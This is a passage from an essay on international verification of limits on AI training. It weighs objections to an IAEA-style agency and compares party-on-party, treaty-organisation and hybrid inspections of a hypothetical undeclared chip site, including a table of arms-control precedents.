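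The missing governments matter more than the missing companies. OpenAI can invite an outside tester, but it operates under American law, and the US government could restrict what a foreign tester sees. A government's signature would not settle much either. *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* (Katz, 2025) reports that China signed a statement in favour of international AI governance at an earlier summit in Paris in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. China still did not sign the more specific statement in 2026.

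### Can anyone control the spread of AI?

Some experts think inspection would fail even if governments wanted it. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely and that verifying a comprehensive ban was technically almost impossible. He said the most advanced work may be secret, and that AI products have many users, spread quickly and can become part of many other systems.

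*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the related objection that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material, but inspectors of AI capabilities would have nothing equivalent to measure. A body that copied the agency without solving this problem would lack the measurements that make the agency's findings reliable.

Both objections are strong against finished models, which anyone can copy once a developer has published the weights. They are weaker against the training of the largest models, which still requires thousands of chips in buildings visible in satellite images.

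That advantage may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 H100 chips can do in about a week. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. But verification would then depend heavily on interviews, whistleblowers and checks on where researchers work. Those seem unlikely to reliably expose a few people with a better algorithm, so Kozyulin may well be right on this point.

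Another objection is political. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews arguments that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. The world may get a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions, rather than a single agency. The UN panel, the national testing institutes, the Paris Call and the US-Chinese channel already look like the beginnings of such a complex.

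Accascina replies that an atomic agency also seemed politically impossible in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. The example shows that politics can change quickly, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not open their weapons programmes to the IAEA in 1957, and the NPT later exempted the nuclear powers from mandatory inspection. An AI body would have to inspect the leading powers from the start, because they have most of the dangerous technology.

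### One suspicious building under three designs

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of inspector would matter. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires states to declare every site with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A building in China, registered as a cold-storage warehouse, uses far more electricity than it should. It might be a bitcoin mine or hold 10,000 undeclared AI chips, which at 700 watts each would draw seven megawatts before cooling. According to Scher and colleagues, that many chips could finish a banned run in about 28 hours. The steps for investigating would be the same if the building were in the United States and China were suspicious.

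Under **party-on-party** inspection, American satellites pick up waste heat and a new power line at an undeclared site in China. The treaty gives each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits, so the United States uses one to inspect the site without making a formal accusation. Its officials enter with Chinese escorts, who may cover some of the equipment. If they count 10,000 AI chips, China should have declared the site. To learn what the chips have been running, they need access to the machines' records, which China may say contain state secrets. China can also delay the team at the gate. The two governments argue in a joint commission where neither can outvote the other. The United States then decides for itself whether to accept China's explanation, impose sanctions or leave the treaty. Other governments hear both accounts but have no evidence of their own.

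In a treaty organisation with rules like the OPCW's, staff cannot start a challenge inspection themselves, so a member has to request one and explain its suspicion. Judging by the OPCW's record, probably no member will. If the United States does request an inspection in China, a council of 41 members has 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it takes 31 votes, and neither country can take part in the decision. Five days may pass between the first warning to China and the inspectors' entry, which is enough time for four banned training runs. The inspectors would therefore look for evidence of past training and could not count on interrupting a run. Their report goes to every member, so nobody has to rely on American intelligence. The council decides whether China broke the treaty and can recommend that the conference of all members suspend some of China's rights. The council can also refer the case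 to the Security Council, where China has a veto.

**Hybrid.** This version combines the automatic trigger from Andersson Sundén and colleagues with the council from Scher and colleagues. A monitoring network compares the warehouse's electricity use with its declared purpose. If the two don't match, it automatically triggers an inspection, so no government has to accuse China and China cannot veto the visit. Because China could falsify its own electricity data, the network also needs satellite images. The organisation's inspectors enter within 24 hours, accompanied by American and Chinese officials. If the building is a bitcoin mine, they can probably tell from the chips and leave the same day. If it is not, they report to the two-member council, where China can veto any finding against itself. The United States could still use the inspectors' report to persuade other countries to impose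 sanctions.

The table marks which steps have a precedent in arms control.

| Step | Party-on-party | Treaty organisation | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the site | Precedent: satellites under SALT I | Precedent: American photographs of North Korea's waste sites | Partial: sensors for nuclear tests, but no network for civilian electricity use |
| Starting the visit | Precedent: short-notice inspections of suspect activities under START I | On paper only: challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention | None for an automatic trigger |
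| Entering | Precedent: national teams under the INF and CFE treaties | Precedent: OPCW inspectors in private plants | Partial: ABACC uses inspectors from both countries |
| Finding out what the chips ran | None | None | None |
| Judging | Precedent: each party under the INF Treaty | Precedent: the IAEA Board on Iran | None for two states judging on behalf of many |
| Blocking | Precedent: refusal of a challenge inspection under the CFE Treaty | On paper only for the council vote, but precedent for a Security Council veto | Precedent: vetoes in the Security Council |
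| Responding | Precedent: American withdrawal from the INF Treaty | Precedent: suspension of Syria's voting rights | Precedent for sanctions, none for attacks that a treaty permits in advance |

There is no precedent for finding out what chips have run, so every design depends on technical methods still under development. Counting undeclared chips is much easier and would be enough to prove a violation under this treaty. A treaty that limited training without requiring states to declare their chips would make inspectors' job much harder.

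If the building were instead in a smaller country, a treaty between the United States and China would give neither of them a right to enter it. The organisation modelled on the OPCW could inspect it under the same rules as a building in China, provided the country had joined. The hybrid would probably work best, because both members of the council would want to know what was inside and neither would have a reason to protect the owner. It would be most effective against countries that had no seat on the council, and some of them might refuse to join for that reason.
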